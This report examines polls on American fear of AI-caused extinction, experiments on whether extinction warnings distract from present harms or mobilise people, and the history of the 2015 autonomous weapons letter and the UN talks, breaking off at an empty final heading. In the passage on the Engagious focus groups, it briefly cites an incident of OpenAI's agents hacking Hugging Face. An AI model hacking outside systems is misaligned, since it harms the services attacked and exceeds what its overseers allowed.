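"Concerned" is an ambiguous word. One person may put the chance of extinction at one in a thousand and be very concerned because the stakes are so high, while another thinks it likely and has stopped worrying. A poll for *Politico* by the London firm Public First asked instead about the size of the risk. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that Public First questioned 2,064 US adults online from 13 to 15 September 2026. Seventeen percent thought it "almost certain"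 that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20 percent called the risk significant and 26 percent called it moderate. Together these make up the 63 percent figure that circulated in mid-September.

Adding the three together gives 63 percent who saw at least a moderate risk. Common Dreams reported this as *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026), and Landymore (2026) made a stronger claim in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. But people who call a risk moderate haven't said that they are afraid of it. Counting only people who saw at least a "significant" risk would have given a headline figure of 37 percent.

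At the high end of the range, 73 percent of respondents in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, were concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. That is easy to agree with, because "could potentially" requires only a possibility and a threat to survival may never materialize. At the low end, Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll that the magazine *The Argument* ran from 29 May to 3 June 2026. In it, 27 percent of 3,008 registered voters thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI.

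| Poll | What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |
| Public First for *Politico*, September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | 63% |
| YouGov, June 2025 | Concerned that AI will end the human race | 43% |
| YouGov, February–March 2026 | Concerned that a technology will end the human race | 41% |
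| Public First for *Politico*, September 2026 | At least a significant risk that AI could destroy humanity | 37% |
| *The Argument*, May–June 2026 | Likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% |

Opinion probably shifted between some of these dates, so wording doesn't explain every difference. But it does explain the 26-point gap between the two Public First rows, which come from the same people on the same days. The difference between YouGov's 46 percent in 2023 and Quinnipiac's 73 percent also comes mostly from the questions, so it doesn't show that fear has soared.

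Public fear of AI may partly be fear of how people will use it. When Quinnipiac asked which worried respondents more, 52 percent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worried that AI models would harm people on their own, and that even more worried about misuse. The distinction matters for legislation because a law against misuse might do nothing about a system that escapes its developer's control.

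Wording made little difference to support for a six-month pause when YouGov randomly gave respondents one of three versions of the question in April 2023. The bare question drew 57 percent support, the version that cited technology leaders' fears drew 61 percent, and the version that added their critics' arguments drew 60 percent. The version with the leaders' fears had drawn 69 percent in YouGov's first poll only days earlier, so something other than the wording mattered more, perhaps the order of questions or the fading news of the letter.

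In the *Politico* poll, respondents chose between pausing because AI was already "good enough" and continuing for its benefits. Forty-eight percent chose to pause and 31 percent to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47 percent preferred to slow down. CBS News also found that most people wanted to slow AI rather than stop it. The public seems to want slower development, but a campaigner who claims majority support for a halt is probably counting many people who would accept a slowdown instead.

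### A gap between liberals and conservatives

In 2023, Americans' concern about AI ending humanity varied far more by age than by ideology. Sixty percent of adults under 30 were concerned, twice the share among people 65 and older. Forty-two percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned. By September 2026, the share had risen to 61 percent among liberals but had barely changed among conservatives, at 44 percent.

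The September warnings can't have started the partisan gap, which had already appeared in a YouGov survey finished on 1 March 2026. In that survey, 46 percent of Democrats and 37 percent of Republicans were concerned about "a technology" ending humanity. Democrats were also much more worried about technology's effects on the environment, economic inequality and discrimination, so their fear of extinction may be part of a wider distrust of technology. Another plausible explanation is that voters are responding to President Trump, who has treated AI as an economic priority and dismissed warnings about existential risk. Voters often follow their own party's leader or react against the other party's. None of these polls tests either explanation.

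The size of the partisan gap varies with the level of risk and the question asked. In the *Politico* poll, 70 percent of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 60 percent of Trump voters, but Landymore notes that the "almost certain" group was evenly split between the two. The gap was wider on how serious AI's risks are, a question that covers far more than extinction. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53 percent of Democrats, 45 percent of Independents and 29 percent of Republicans considered those risks very serious. A pause was favoured by 58 percent of Harris voters and 44 percent of Trump voters.

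Clearer Thinking, which runs psychological studies, found no statistically significant effect of politics on overall concern about AI. Its measure combined 16 worries, including inequality and the suffering of AI systems, so it could miss a split on extinction alone. The finding is still a reason for caution about claims that the public is polarised on AI. Conservatives are about as worried as they were in 2023, while liberals have become more worried. Conservatives have not turned against the idea that AI is dangerous, as many did with climate change. A Republican who wants to regulate frontier AI would still find most Trump voters willing to believe that the risk is real.

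### Worry without salience

In *The Argument*'s poll from early summer 2026, the voters who cared most about AI and the voters who feared extinction from it were largely different people. Twenty-seven percent thought extinction from AI likely, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two top issues. Since 25 percent thought extinction likely without naming AI as a top issue, only about 2 percent did both. Roughly two-thirds of the voters who named AI therefore did not think extinction likely, though rounding in the figures makes that fraction approximate. Something else about AI concerned them, perhaps jobs, children or data centres.

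Gallup's monthly question is a harder test because respondents have no list to choose from. Gallup asks, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" and sorts the answers into categories afterwards. The category closest to AI in Gallup's *Most Important Problem* (2026) is "Advancement of computers/technology". In July 2026, it rounded to zero among 1,200 respondents, which means that fewer than about six people gave such an answer. It was 1 percent in August and September. In September, 30 percent named the government or poor leadership, 13 percent the cost of living and 10 percent immigration.

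Interviewers may have recorded some answers about AI under other categories, such as unemployment, but unemployment also stood at only 1 percent, so it can't include many of them. The environment, including climate change, scored 1 percent as well. An issue can therefore score very low on this question and still have whole government departments and a large body of law devoted to it.

Gallup began its September interviews on the first of the month, before Coxon resigned, so they may have come too early to register much of the alarm. A Reuters/Ipsos poll published on 7 October found that most voters wanted new regulations and thought the administration and Congress were taking AI's risks too lightly, according to Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don't Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026). The next day, Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*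 (2026) reported that 64 percent held that view in a poll by the Associated Press and NORC. Three weeks later, however, Saad's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (2026) listed the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran as voters' top priorities.

In the Quinnipiac poll, 86 percent supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9 percent opposed it, so a legislator who votes for such a bill has little to fear from the public. But because AI has low salience, a legislator can also quietly let the bill die with little risk, as long as voters choose between candidates on other issues, such as food prices. This favours whoever follows the bill most closely, usually the companies it would regulate. In Kingdon's terms, the polls show a national mood in which the public would accept action on AI but hardly demands it.

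That could change quickly. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, discussing *The Argument*'s results with Jain, worried that only a crisis would make the issue salient. Jain compared AI with abortion. Polls had long shown that ending *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights, would be unpopular, but they gave little sign of how badly it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned it in 2022. The comparison may be too favorable to AI campaigners, because voters knew exactly which right they had lost and which party to blame, while after an AI disaster they might argue for months about what they had lost and who was responsible.

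## What extinction warnings change in readers and in legislators

Unlike polls, experiments can show whether a warning makes people worry about AI or care less about something else. Most experiments so far have tested ordinary readers. The results suggest that extinction headlines make people somewhat more afraid of extinction without reducing their concern about present harms, but that such warnings do little to get people to act. The main studies of legislators tested other messages about AI, not a catastrophe frame.

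### The distraction argument

In June 2023, shortly after the Center for AI Safety published its extinction statement, Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, called such talk a "fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". She thought it diverted attention from the problem that regulation needed to solve. The same month, an editorial in the journal *Nature* argued that talk of AI destroying humanity served technology companies' agenda and hindered regulation of the harms AI was already causing. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, quotes its view that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". In October, Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, warned that putting hypothetical harms first "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention".

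The argument assumes only that attention is scarce, so it can hold even if extinction is possible. Blake Richards and three co-authors added in the magazine *Noema* in July 2023 that people take cues from one another about what deserves attention, so a whole society's attention can concentrate on one subject.

Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo raised a version of this worry in *Nature* in 2016, years before ChatGPT. In 2022, an expert interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that stories about artificial general intelligence are vivid and easy to tell, but that this doesn't make it the greatest risk.

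But total attention to AI can grow. Someone who reads that AI could kill everyone may go on to read about AI in general, and so learn about biased hiring software. The extinction story may have taken space from sports coverage rather than from other stories about AI. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examines each premise of the argument that extinction warnings distract from present harms. It concludes that the argument is "largely unsupported", because attention to immediate concerns has not fallen and has sometimes grown. That is a reasonable reply to anyone who predicted a collapse in attention, but a weaker one to someone who thinks attention to present harms would have grown faster without the warnings.

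### What five headlines do to a reader

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such narratives draw individual readers' attention away from those harms. They ran three experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The first experiment had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Each person took part in only one experiment.

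In each experiment, the researchers randomly divided participants into four groups. One group read five headlines with short opening texts that presented AI as a catastrophic risk. Another read about AI's present harms and a third about its benefits, while the control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups would see different content in similar prose. Depending on the experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing existential and immediate harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how great their impact would be if they happened.

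The extinction headlines modestly raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines had also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how those ratings changed relative to the control group.

| What participants rated about immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change after extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
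|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact if they happened | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they happened | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

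A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, a few would fall below 0.05 by chance, so they adjusted the p-values upwards.

Six of the seven changes are increases, including the only one that passes the test. The seventh, a 0.42-point fall in the second study, narrowly misses the threshold. If the fall was real, it is what Whittaker's side would predict, since a biased hiring tool may seem less important to someone who has just read about human extinction. The larger third study found no such fall, so chance is the more likely explanation, although that study included no Britons.

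Participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely. Yet they rated the impact of the two about equally if they happened, which is strange given that one was a global catastrophe. The rating scale may not have gone high enough to show a difference, or people may not have taken the catastrophe scenario literally.

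The experiments are good evidence about readers' opinions just after they have seen a few headlines, but much weaker evidence about newsrooms and legislatures, which have to divide limited space and time. A participant can rate both bias and extinction ten out of ten, but an editor can't lead with both and a committee can't give the same hour to both. Most of the critics in 2023 were talking about regulation, money and legislative time, which the ratings don't measure. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, likewise treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding and regulatory attention. It cites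 Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

### Grants, searches and government agendas

Some evidence from 2023 suggests that extinction warnings did not make it harder for organisations working on AI's present harms to raise money. The Ford Foundation, one of their main supporters, gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, nearly four times as much per year. Its grants to the Distributed AI Research Institute, which also studies present harms, rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. On 1 November 2023, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for such work.

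These figures rule out a sudden collapse in funding, but not much else. Foundations can take months to approve a grant, so the August awards may have been decided before the open letters. ChatGPT was also drawing donors to every part of the field.

Google searches offer a quicker measure. An analysis from late 2023 used search data from January 2022 onwards and a simple causal model in which general interest in AI affects both interest in extinction and interest in other AI topics, such as copyright. Interest in extinction may also affect the other topics directly. After adjusting for general interest in AI, the analysis attributes any remaining link between extinction and, say, copyright to extinction talk.

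The analysis covered 14 topics, people and organisations. When interest in extinction rose by one standard deviation, searches for copyright fell by about 0.3 standard deviations and searches for AI ethics by 0.1. Searches for the Algorithmic Justice League rose by 0.3, and searches for Emily Bender, a linguist who criticises AI hype, rose by 0.4. The other ten results were too close to zero to interpret.

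The model works only if nothing outside it affects both kinds of search. If witnesses at a Senate hearing discussed both extinction and bias, people would look up both, and the model would wrongly count the extra searches for bias as an effect of the extinction talk. That error could hide cases where extinction warnings did draw attention away from bias. The four clear results also allow a less reassuring reading, since the two gains were for a critic and a campaign group and the two losses were for topics. Reporters covering the extinction warnings may have quoted critics more often without writing more about the harms those critics study, but the data are too weak to show whether this happened.

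Governments did not drop present harms either. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as dangerous models. The British government's AI Safety Summit in November fits the distraction argument better, because three of its four roundtables on risk concerned extinction-related subjects and only one dealt with threats to democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers replied that existing international and national processes were better suited to the other harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* compares the summit with climate summits, which concentrate on global warming rather than habitat loss or air pollution. The comparison is fair up to a point, but bias in a chatbot with users in a hundred countries is also an international problem.

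The evidence makes a large distraction effect in 2023 unlikely. It can't exclude a small one, and it covers only the first months after the warnings.

### Which harms people will act on

Warning readers about extinction can leave their other concerns about AI intact and still do little to help campaigners. Politicians may never notice that readers are more worried about extinction if those readers don't sign petitions, march or write to anyone.

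In a preregistered randomised trial of March 2026, Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, had 3,467 British adults read about harms from AI and then measured how willing they were to act. On the trial's index of willingness, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest score. The organisation's funding proposal on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, had described a "mobilization gap" between public concern about AI and active participation, and promised evidence that AI safety campaigners and their funders could use immediately.

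The index measures the harms relative to one another, so a score of 14 does not mean that 14 percent of people would act. More than a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end, but that figure covers every harm in the trial, so it can't show how effective the extinction warning was.

Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. People were also more willing to act on harms that were happening now and on harms to others for whom they felt responsible. Social Change Lab had expected anger to matter, and had listed grievances first among the ingredients of a successful movement in an article for Waging Nonviolence (2025). The trial did not randomly assign people to be made angry, so anger may simply be more common among people who would have acted anyway.

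An American study, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), reached a similar result by another method. The team wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In October 2025, 1,063 Americans each saw 15 sets of four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Forcing people to choose avoids a weakness of rating scales, which allow every message to score highly.

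Messages about jobs did best, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk came last. Existential risk ranked worst or second worst in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, although the summary describes it as the worst theme "across all demographics". Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, mainly among Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

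The test shows which messages people find more compelling than others, not what they do after reading one. Even the most compelling theme may not produce much political action. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but tended to see retraining as their own responsibility and rarely connected the problem with politics.

Both tests come from groups that want more public action on AI risk, so neither group had an obvious reason to make extinction warnings look weak. But two of the four researchers behind the American test work for the Seismic Foundation, and they use its earlier research to recommend campaigning on everyday harms. They were therefore testing a strategy they already favoured. It would be reassuring if a team with no stake in campaign strategy repeated the work.

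### Why extinction does badly

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations. People push away reminders of death, they find rapid AI progress hard to believe because they underestimate exponential growth, and they engage less with dangers that have no connection to their own lives. The message test didn't examine any of these directly, and its results fit the first poorly because messages about weapons of mass destruction, which also remind people of death, outperformed those about existential risk.

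The third explanation is stronger. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, affected opinion and policy even though it concerned an abstract catastrophe. They reply that audiences knew about Hiroshima and that millions still remembered the Second World War. If that explains the film's effect, extinction warnings lack a familiar example, and an event could supply one.

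*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports a test of AI risk stories, one of which had an identifiable victim of a nerve agent designed by AI. That story was the most compelling, even though it was hypothetical and set in the future while the others came from real news reports. This suggests that campaigners could make catastrophe more persuasive by describing what happens to a particular person.

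Focus groups run by the research firm Engagious in the summer of 2026 came close to testing the effect of a real example. Participants turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened to a script. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For August, the firm replaced the warnings with an account of OpenAI's agents hacking Hugging Face, an incident most participants had not heard about. Both liberal and conservative groups took catastrophe much more seriously after this change.

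The groups were small, and Engagious did not randomly assign people to the two scripts. It also changed other parts of the script, including an acknowledgement that the danger sounded like science fiction. The result suggests an effect worth testing but does not measure it.

Participants in the July groups supported six proposed policies, including government testing of models, mandatory incident reports and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Campaigners and legislators may therefore be able to build support for measures against catastrophic risk without first persuading voters that AI could kill them. Conservatives accepted these specific measures more readily than "more regulation" in general, which they associated with bureaucracy.

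Tone can also change what people want done. Johanna Roniger had about 1,200 Americans read articles on existential risk that she had written to arouse fear, hope or a mixture of the two. Fear raised people's sense of the danger most and had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause. Hope raised support for regulation most, partly because readers became more confident that regulation would work. Roniger acknowledges that the articles differed in more than emotion and that some of her analysis was exploratory. Still, her results suggest that readers frightened by an article may not demand a law if they see no reason to think it would help.

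### Who delivers the message

The Engagious groups suggest that the same warning can persuade one side of politics and leave the other unmoved, depending on who gives it. Mitts and Raviv (2024), in *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation*, designed an experiment to test whether people respond to an argument or to the person making it. In a representative US survey, they randomly varied both the content of a media message and its source, then measured support for AI regulation through questions and small tasks that stand in for real behaviour. The messages covered racial bias in automated decisions, automation at work and the social effects of language models. None covered extinction, so the experiment can't show whether a senator or a scientist would warn of it more persuasively.

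Political conflict over AI may discourage people from acting on the issue. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Many respondents were pessimistic about AI's effect on work and wanted government to intervene. The study then presented competing political narratives about AI and the economy and recorded whether people signed real petitions on Change.org. It concludes that politicising AI reduces its potential to mobilise people. Because the narratives concerned the economy, the finding applies to extinction warnings only by analogy, but it suggests that AI risk could mobilise fewer people if it became one party's cause.

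### Whether policy needs a mobilised public

Extinction warnings may be useful for policy even if they score low in message tests, because an average can hide a small number of people whom a message affects deeply. Trippenbach and colleagues note that members of the AI safety community, themselves included, were "moved to action by the early warnings of mortal danger". A warning may recruit the few people who start institutes and draft bills even if almost everyone else is unmoved, and these policy entrepreneurs can matter more than a large petition.

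Campaigners can also go straight to politicians. With a team of three, ControlAI used arguments about catastrophic risk to persuade more than a hundred British parliamentarians from different parties to back AI safety measures publicly. Wiblin (2026) suggests in *Feel powerless about AI risk?* that such warnings might work on politicians in particular because they are especially afraid of being blamed for a disaster they had been warned about, a reason that doesn't apply to voters.

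But a public statement of support counts only as talk on the outcome scale. Turning that support into a binding rule usually means overcoming organised opposition, and at that stage a politician may want to know that voters care. Wiblin himself thinks salience is what's missing.

Campaigning on present harms also has a weakness. A town that blocks a data centre because of its water use gains no power to inspect a frontier model. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that concern about jobs and children can create demand for broader controls on AI, but they tested only which message people prefer. None of these studies tracked whether people angry about one harm came to support rules on another.

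### How public attention reaches Congress

The most detailed source of evidence about lawmakers is Schiff's study of what the public, the *New York Times* and members of Congress wrote about AI from 2017 to 2019. The links described earlier come from its first stage, which compared counts within the same week and so can't show which group's counts changed first.

In the second stage, Schiff used a method called vector autoregression to predict how many AI posts Congress would write in a given week from the previous two weeks' figures for Congress, the public and the newspaper. If the public's earlier posts improve the prediction beyond what Congress's own earlier posts provide, public attention "leads" congressional attention in a statistical sense. The model also predicts the figures for the public and the newspaper this way, so it allows for influence in any direction. Schiff then simulated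 a sudden burst of posts from one group and traced what the model predicted for the others over the following weeks.

Bursts of public posts led to more posts from Congress, but not the reverse. Public posting accounted for about 9 to 10 percent of the variation in congressional attention. The *Times* seemed to have a smaller influence, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect.

He repeated both stages for each of his three frames. The table gives the results of the first stage, with p-values in brackets.

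| Rise in posts from Congress in a week with unusually high… | All AI content | Innovation | Ethics | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public posting | 22% (0.003) | 20% (0.015) | 13% (0.149) | 4% (0.733) |
| *New York Times* coverage | 13% (0.024) | 18% (0.012) | 14% (0.079) | 4% (0.736) |

The estimated links for ethics are about as large as the *Times*'s overall link, but they aren't statistically significant, while the overall link is. Congress wrote only about two ethics posts a week on average, and with so few posts a real effect is hard to tell from noise. The result therefore doesn't show that Congress ignored ethical concerns. For competition, there is little sign of any link.

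The study is also limited evidence of how newspapers frame AI. Schiff counted a frame as present if an article contained any of its keywords, and a long article will usually contain several. By this measure, about 90 percent of the *Times* articles used the innovation frame and 68 percent the ethics frame, so most must have used both. No frame was devoted to catastrophe. Because the ethics category included safety, a post about losing control of AI could be grouped with one about biased facial recognition.

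Two of Schiff's other results cast some doubt on the idea that coverage alarms the public, which then puts pressure on Congress. Unusually heavy *Times* coverage had no detectable link with public posting in the same week. Ethics also grew to about half of Congress's posts on AI, but only from 5 or 6 percent to 8 percent of the public's. Something else must have drawn lawmakers to the subject, quite possibly experts. Schiff (2022), in *Setting the Agenda for AI*, concluded that the American AI agenda of those years remained primarily expert-driven.

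### An experiment on state legislators

The strongest causal evidence about lawmakers comes from *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, a preregistered field experiment. Working with an AI think tank, the researchers emailed more than 7,300 American state legislative offices about AI policy. Some emails told a story, some gave expert information, and control emails only described the think tank. The emails also emphasised either technological competition or ethics. The researchers recorded who clicked on links to further material and who registered for and attended a webinar.

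Expert information increased engagement by 28 percent over the control email, and stories by 34 percent. The two were about equally effective, which is surprising for such a technical subject. These are relative increases, so if 100 of every 1,000 offices had responded to the control email, about 128 would have responded to expert information and 134 to a story.

The emails about ethics did as well as those about competition. This is some reason to think that the weak ethics result in the study of Congress comes from that study's method rather than from lawmakers' indifference. But that study tracks what politicians choose to say in public, while the email study tracks what their offices will read in private.

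Offices in more professional legislatures engaged more, as did those in states with less experience of AI policy. A think tank may therefore have most to gain where legislators have staff to read its emails but have not yet settled on an approach. However, opening a link takes an aide only a few seconds, and the experiment did not track bills or votes. None of its emails focused on extinction. A similar experiment could add one that did and record whether recipients asked for a briefing or deleted it.

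## The 2015 letter on autonomous weapons and the United Nations talks

In July 2015, AI researchers published a letter calling for a ban on weapons that attack targets without a human decision, and newspapers around the world covered it. Governments were already discussing such weapons at the United Nations (UN) in Geneva. In November 2026, more than eleven years after the letter, they agreed to work on the subject for two more years, without deciding whether the result will be a treaty.

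### Two open letters

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit founded in 2014 to reduce large-scale risks from technology, organised two open letters in 2015. The first, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), followed a January conference in Puerto Rico that about 70 researchers attended, with no reporters invited. The letter called for more research on making AI systems reliable and useful to society, and described the risks in mild terms such as "potential pitfalls". Its signatories included Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, the three founders of DeepMind, Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk.

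Statt's story for the technology site CNET, *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines* (2015), began with a "sociopathic supercomputer" that might one day enslave humanity. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, complained in *Let's Get Prepared!* (2015) that within a day the media had called the letter "apocalyptic". Bart Selman, a computer scientist who contributed to the letter, told Popular Science in *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) that it was meant to show the press that an AI takeover was only one possible worry, and not a big one for researchers like him.

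Other reporters were more careful. AFP's *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015) listed indiscriminate weapons, liability for driverless cars and loss of control as subjects for research. The alarmed reporters did have a basis for connecting the letter with superintelligence, since the research document that accompanied it had a section on the subject. Days later, Musk gave $10 million for research and warned that civilisation might not recover from some outcomes. Popular Science then added a note admitting that it had underplayed the institute's interest in superintelligence.

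The second letter made a political demand for a ban on offensive weapons "beyond meaningful human control". The letter was Russell's idea, according to GBH's *Researchers warn against autonomous weapons arms race* (2015), and he and Toby Walsh, an AI professor in Australia, announced it at a conference in Buenos Aires on 28 July. The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) defines autonomous weapons as those that "select and engage targets without human intervention". An armed quadcopter that hunts for people who meet set criteria qualifies, but a cruise missile or remotely piloted drone for which humans make every targeting decision does not. The signatories feared an arms race that would make such weapons "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", cheap enough for terrorists and for warlords seeking to carry out ethnic cleansing. In an early count, the Future of Life Institute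 (2015) listed 2,981 AI and robotics researchers and 17,190 other signatories.

The letter warned of mass killing by people who had acquired a new weapon. Some headline writers added a machine with aims of its own, which was not part of the warning. LiveScience used "Ban Killer Robots Before They Take Over", BuzzFeed described Musk and Hawking as saving us "From The Terminators", and the blog Informed Comment reprinted the letter under the title *Ban real-life Terminator Robots! So say Hawking, Wozniak, Musk, Chomsky* (2015). The *New York Times* used the more sober phrase "military robots".

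Stop Killer Robots' *Media Coverage on Killer Robots* (2015) lists 1,821 articles in 41 languages, about a third of them in English. The total is inflated because it includes many reprints of the same wire stories and some articles about Hawking's question-and-answer session on Reddit. Still, few statements by computer scientists had ever received such wide coverage.

The phrase "killer robots" was already in use when journalists covered the 2015 letter. Human Rights Watch and other organisations had launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in April 2013, choosing a name that reporters would remember. The press added references to the Terminator and to machines taking over.

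### Two attempts to renew attention in 2017

The study of 325 US news sources described earlier found that the "killer robots" frame took up a shrinking share of AI coverage after 2015. Musk and the Future of Life Institute both tried to revive interest in 2017, but they were concerned about different dangers.

In July 2017, Musk told a meeting of US state governors that AI was a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilisation. He urged them to regulate it before a disaster, and said people would not know how to react until they saw robots killing people in the street. Doug Ducey, the governor of Arizona, said he was surprised by a call for regulation before anyone knew exactly what they were dealing with. Musk's speech was a clear example of the catastrophe frame, but he brought the governors no bill to consider, and they had no say over weapons treaties. In August, he and 115 other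 founders of robotics and AI companies wrote to the UN about autonomous weapons, a narrower subject that diplomats already had on their agenda.

The institute and Russell released *Slaughterbots*, a short film that campaigners showed in Geneva during a week of UN talks, in November 2017. In the film, a salesman demonstrates a palm-sized drone that recognises a face and fires an explosive into the skull, and unknown attackers then use swarms of them to kill politicians and students. Millions of people watched it online. Paul Scharre, who had helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, replied in the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* that the danger from small drones was real but that the film ignored the defences armies would build. The film showed who would be killed and how, which most extinction warnings leave vague, but it did not change the position of any major military power.

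### Thirteen years in Geneva

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty to which states can add protocols, each covering one type of weapon. In 2013, Christof Heyns, the UN's expert on unlawful killings, reported on lethal autonomous weapons. Member states then agreed to hold an informal meeting in 2014, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Timeline of LAWS in the CCW*. They held a second in April 2015, three months before the open letter, and a third in 2016.

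About every five years, the members also hold a review conference, which can change the status of the talks. These conferences work like policy windows whose dates campaigners know years ahead. The December 2016 conference set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which made the talks formal. Communications of the ACM (2015) reported that Walsh wanted the July letter to "help move the UN talks along", and this change is the best candidate for such an effect. But it came 17 months after the letter and was an ordinary next step after three informal meetings.

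The group's main product in its early years was a list of 11 guiding principles, which CCW members adopted in 2019. The principles affirm that the law of war applies to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for using them, but they do not ban anything. The British disarmament organisation Article 36 (2019) points out that governments had finalised all but one of the principles the year before. France and Germany later promoted the list as a political declaration.

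The 2021 review conference ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Al Arabiya's *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate killer robots* (2021) reported a warning from Felix Baumann, Switzerland's disarmament ambassador, that technology might overtake the talks. Supporters of a treaty then turned to the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough to pass a resolution. Cyprus Mail's *Nations meet at UN for killer robot talks as regulation lags* (2025) says 164 states supported the Assembly's 2023 resolution, which was the count in committee. In October 2023, the UN Secretary-General and the head of the Red Cross had asked governments to conclude a treaty by 2026, according to Global Issues' *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems* (2023).

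Further resolutions followed, and 96 states attended consultations in New York in May 2025. On 29 October 2026, a General Assembly committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for the CCW to "advance to negotiations". *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) lists the five opponents as the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel. The United States had voted for the milder 2023 resolution. Such votes are not binding, and the CCW's members had to decide the matter again in Geneva three weeks later.

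At the United Nations talks, supporters of a treaty lost most of what they had asked for. Magnus Løvold, whose newsletter favours a treaty, describes the last night in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). At the start of the week, a majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By about two o'clock on Saturday morning, 21 November, the draft no longer promised a treaty, but it still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both. By half past three, the draft said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned "prohibitions and restrictions".

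According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the expert group now has until the end of 2028 to draft an instrument, and states will decide only afterwards whether it is binding. The conference's Swiss president called this a "significant step forward", while the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. The president's view has some merit, since the group must now produce a text rather than just discuss the subject. But either Russia or the United States can still prevent the text from becoming law.

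### Why there is no treaty

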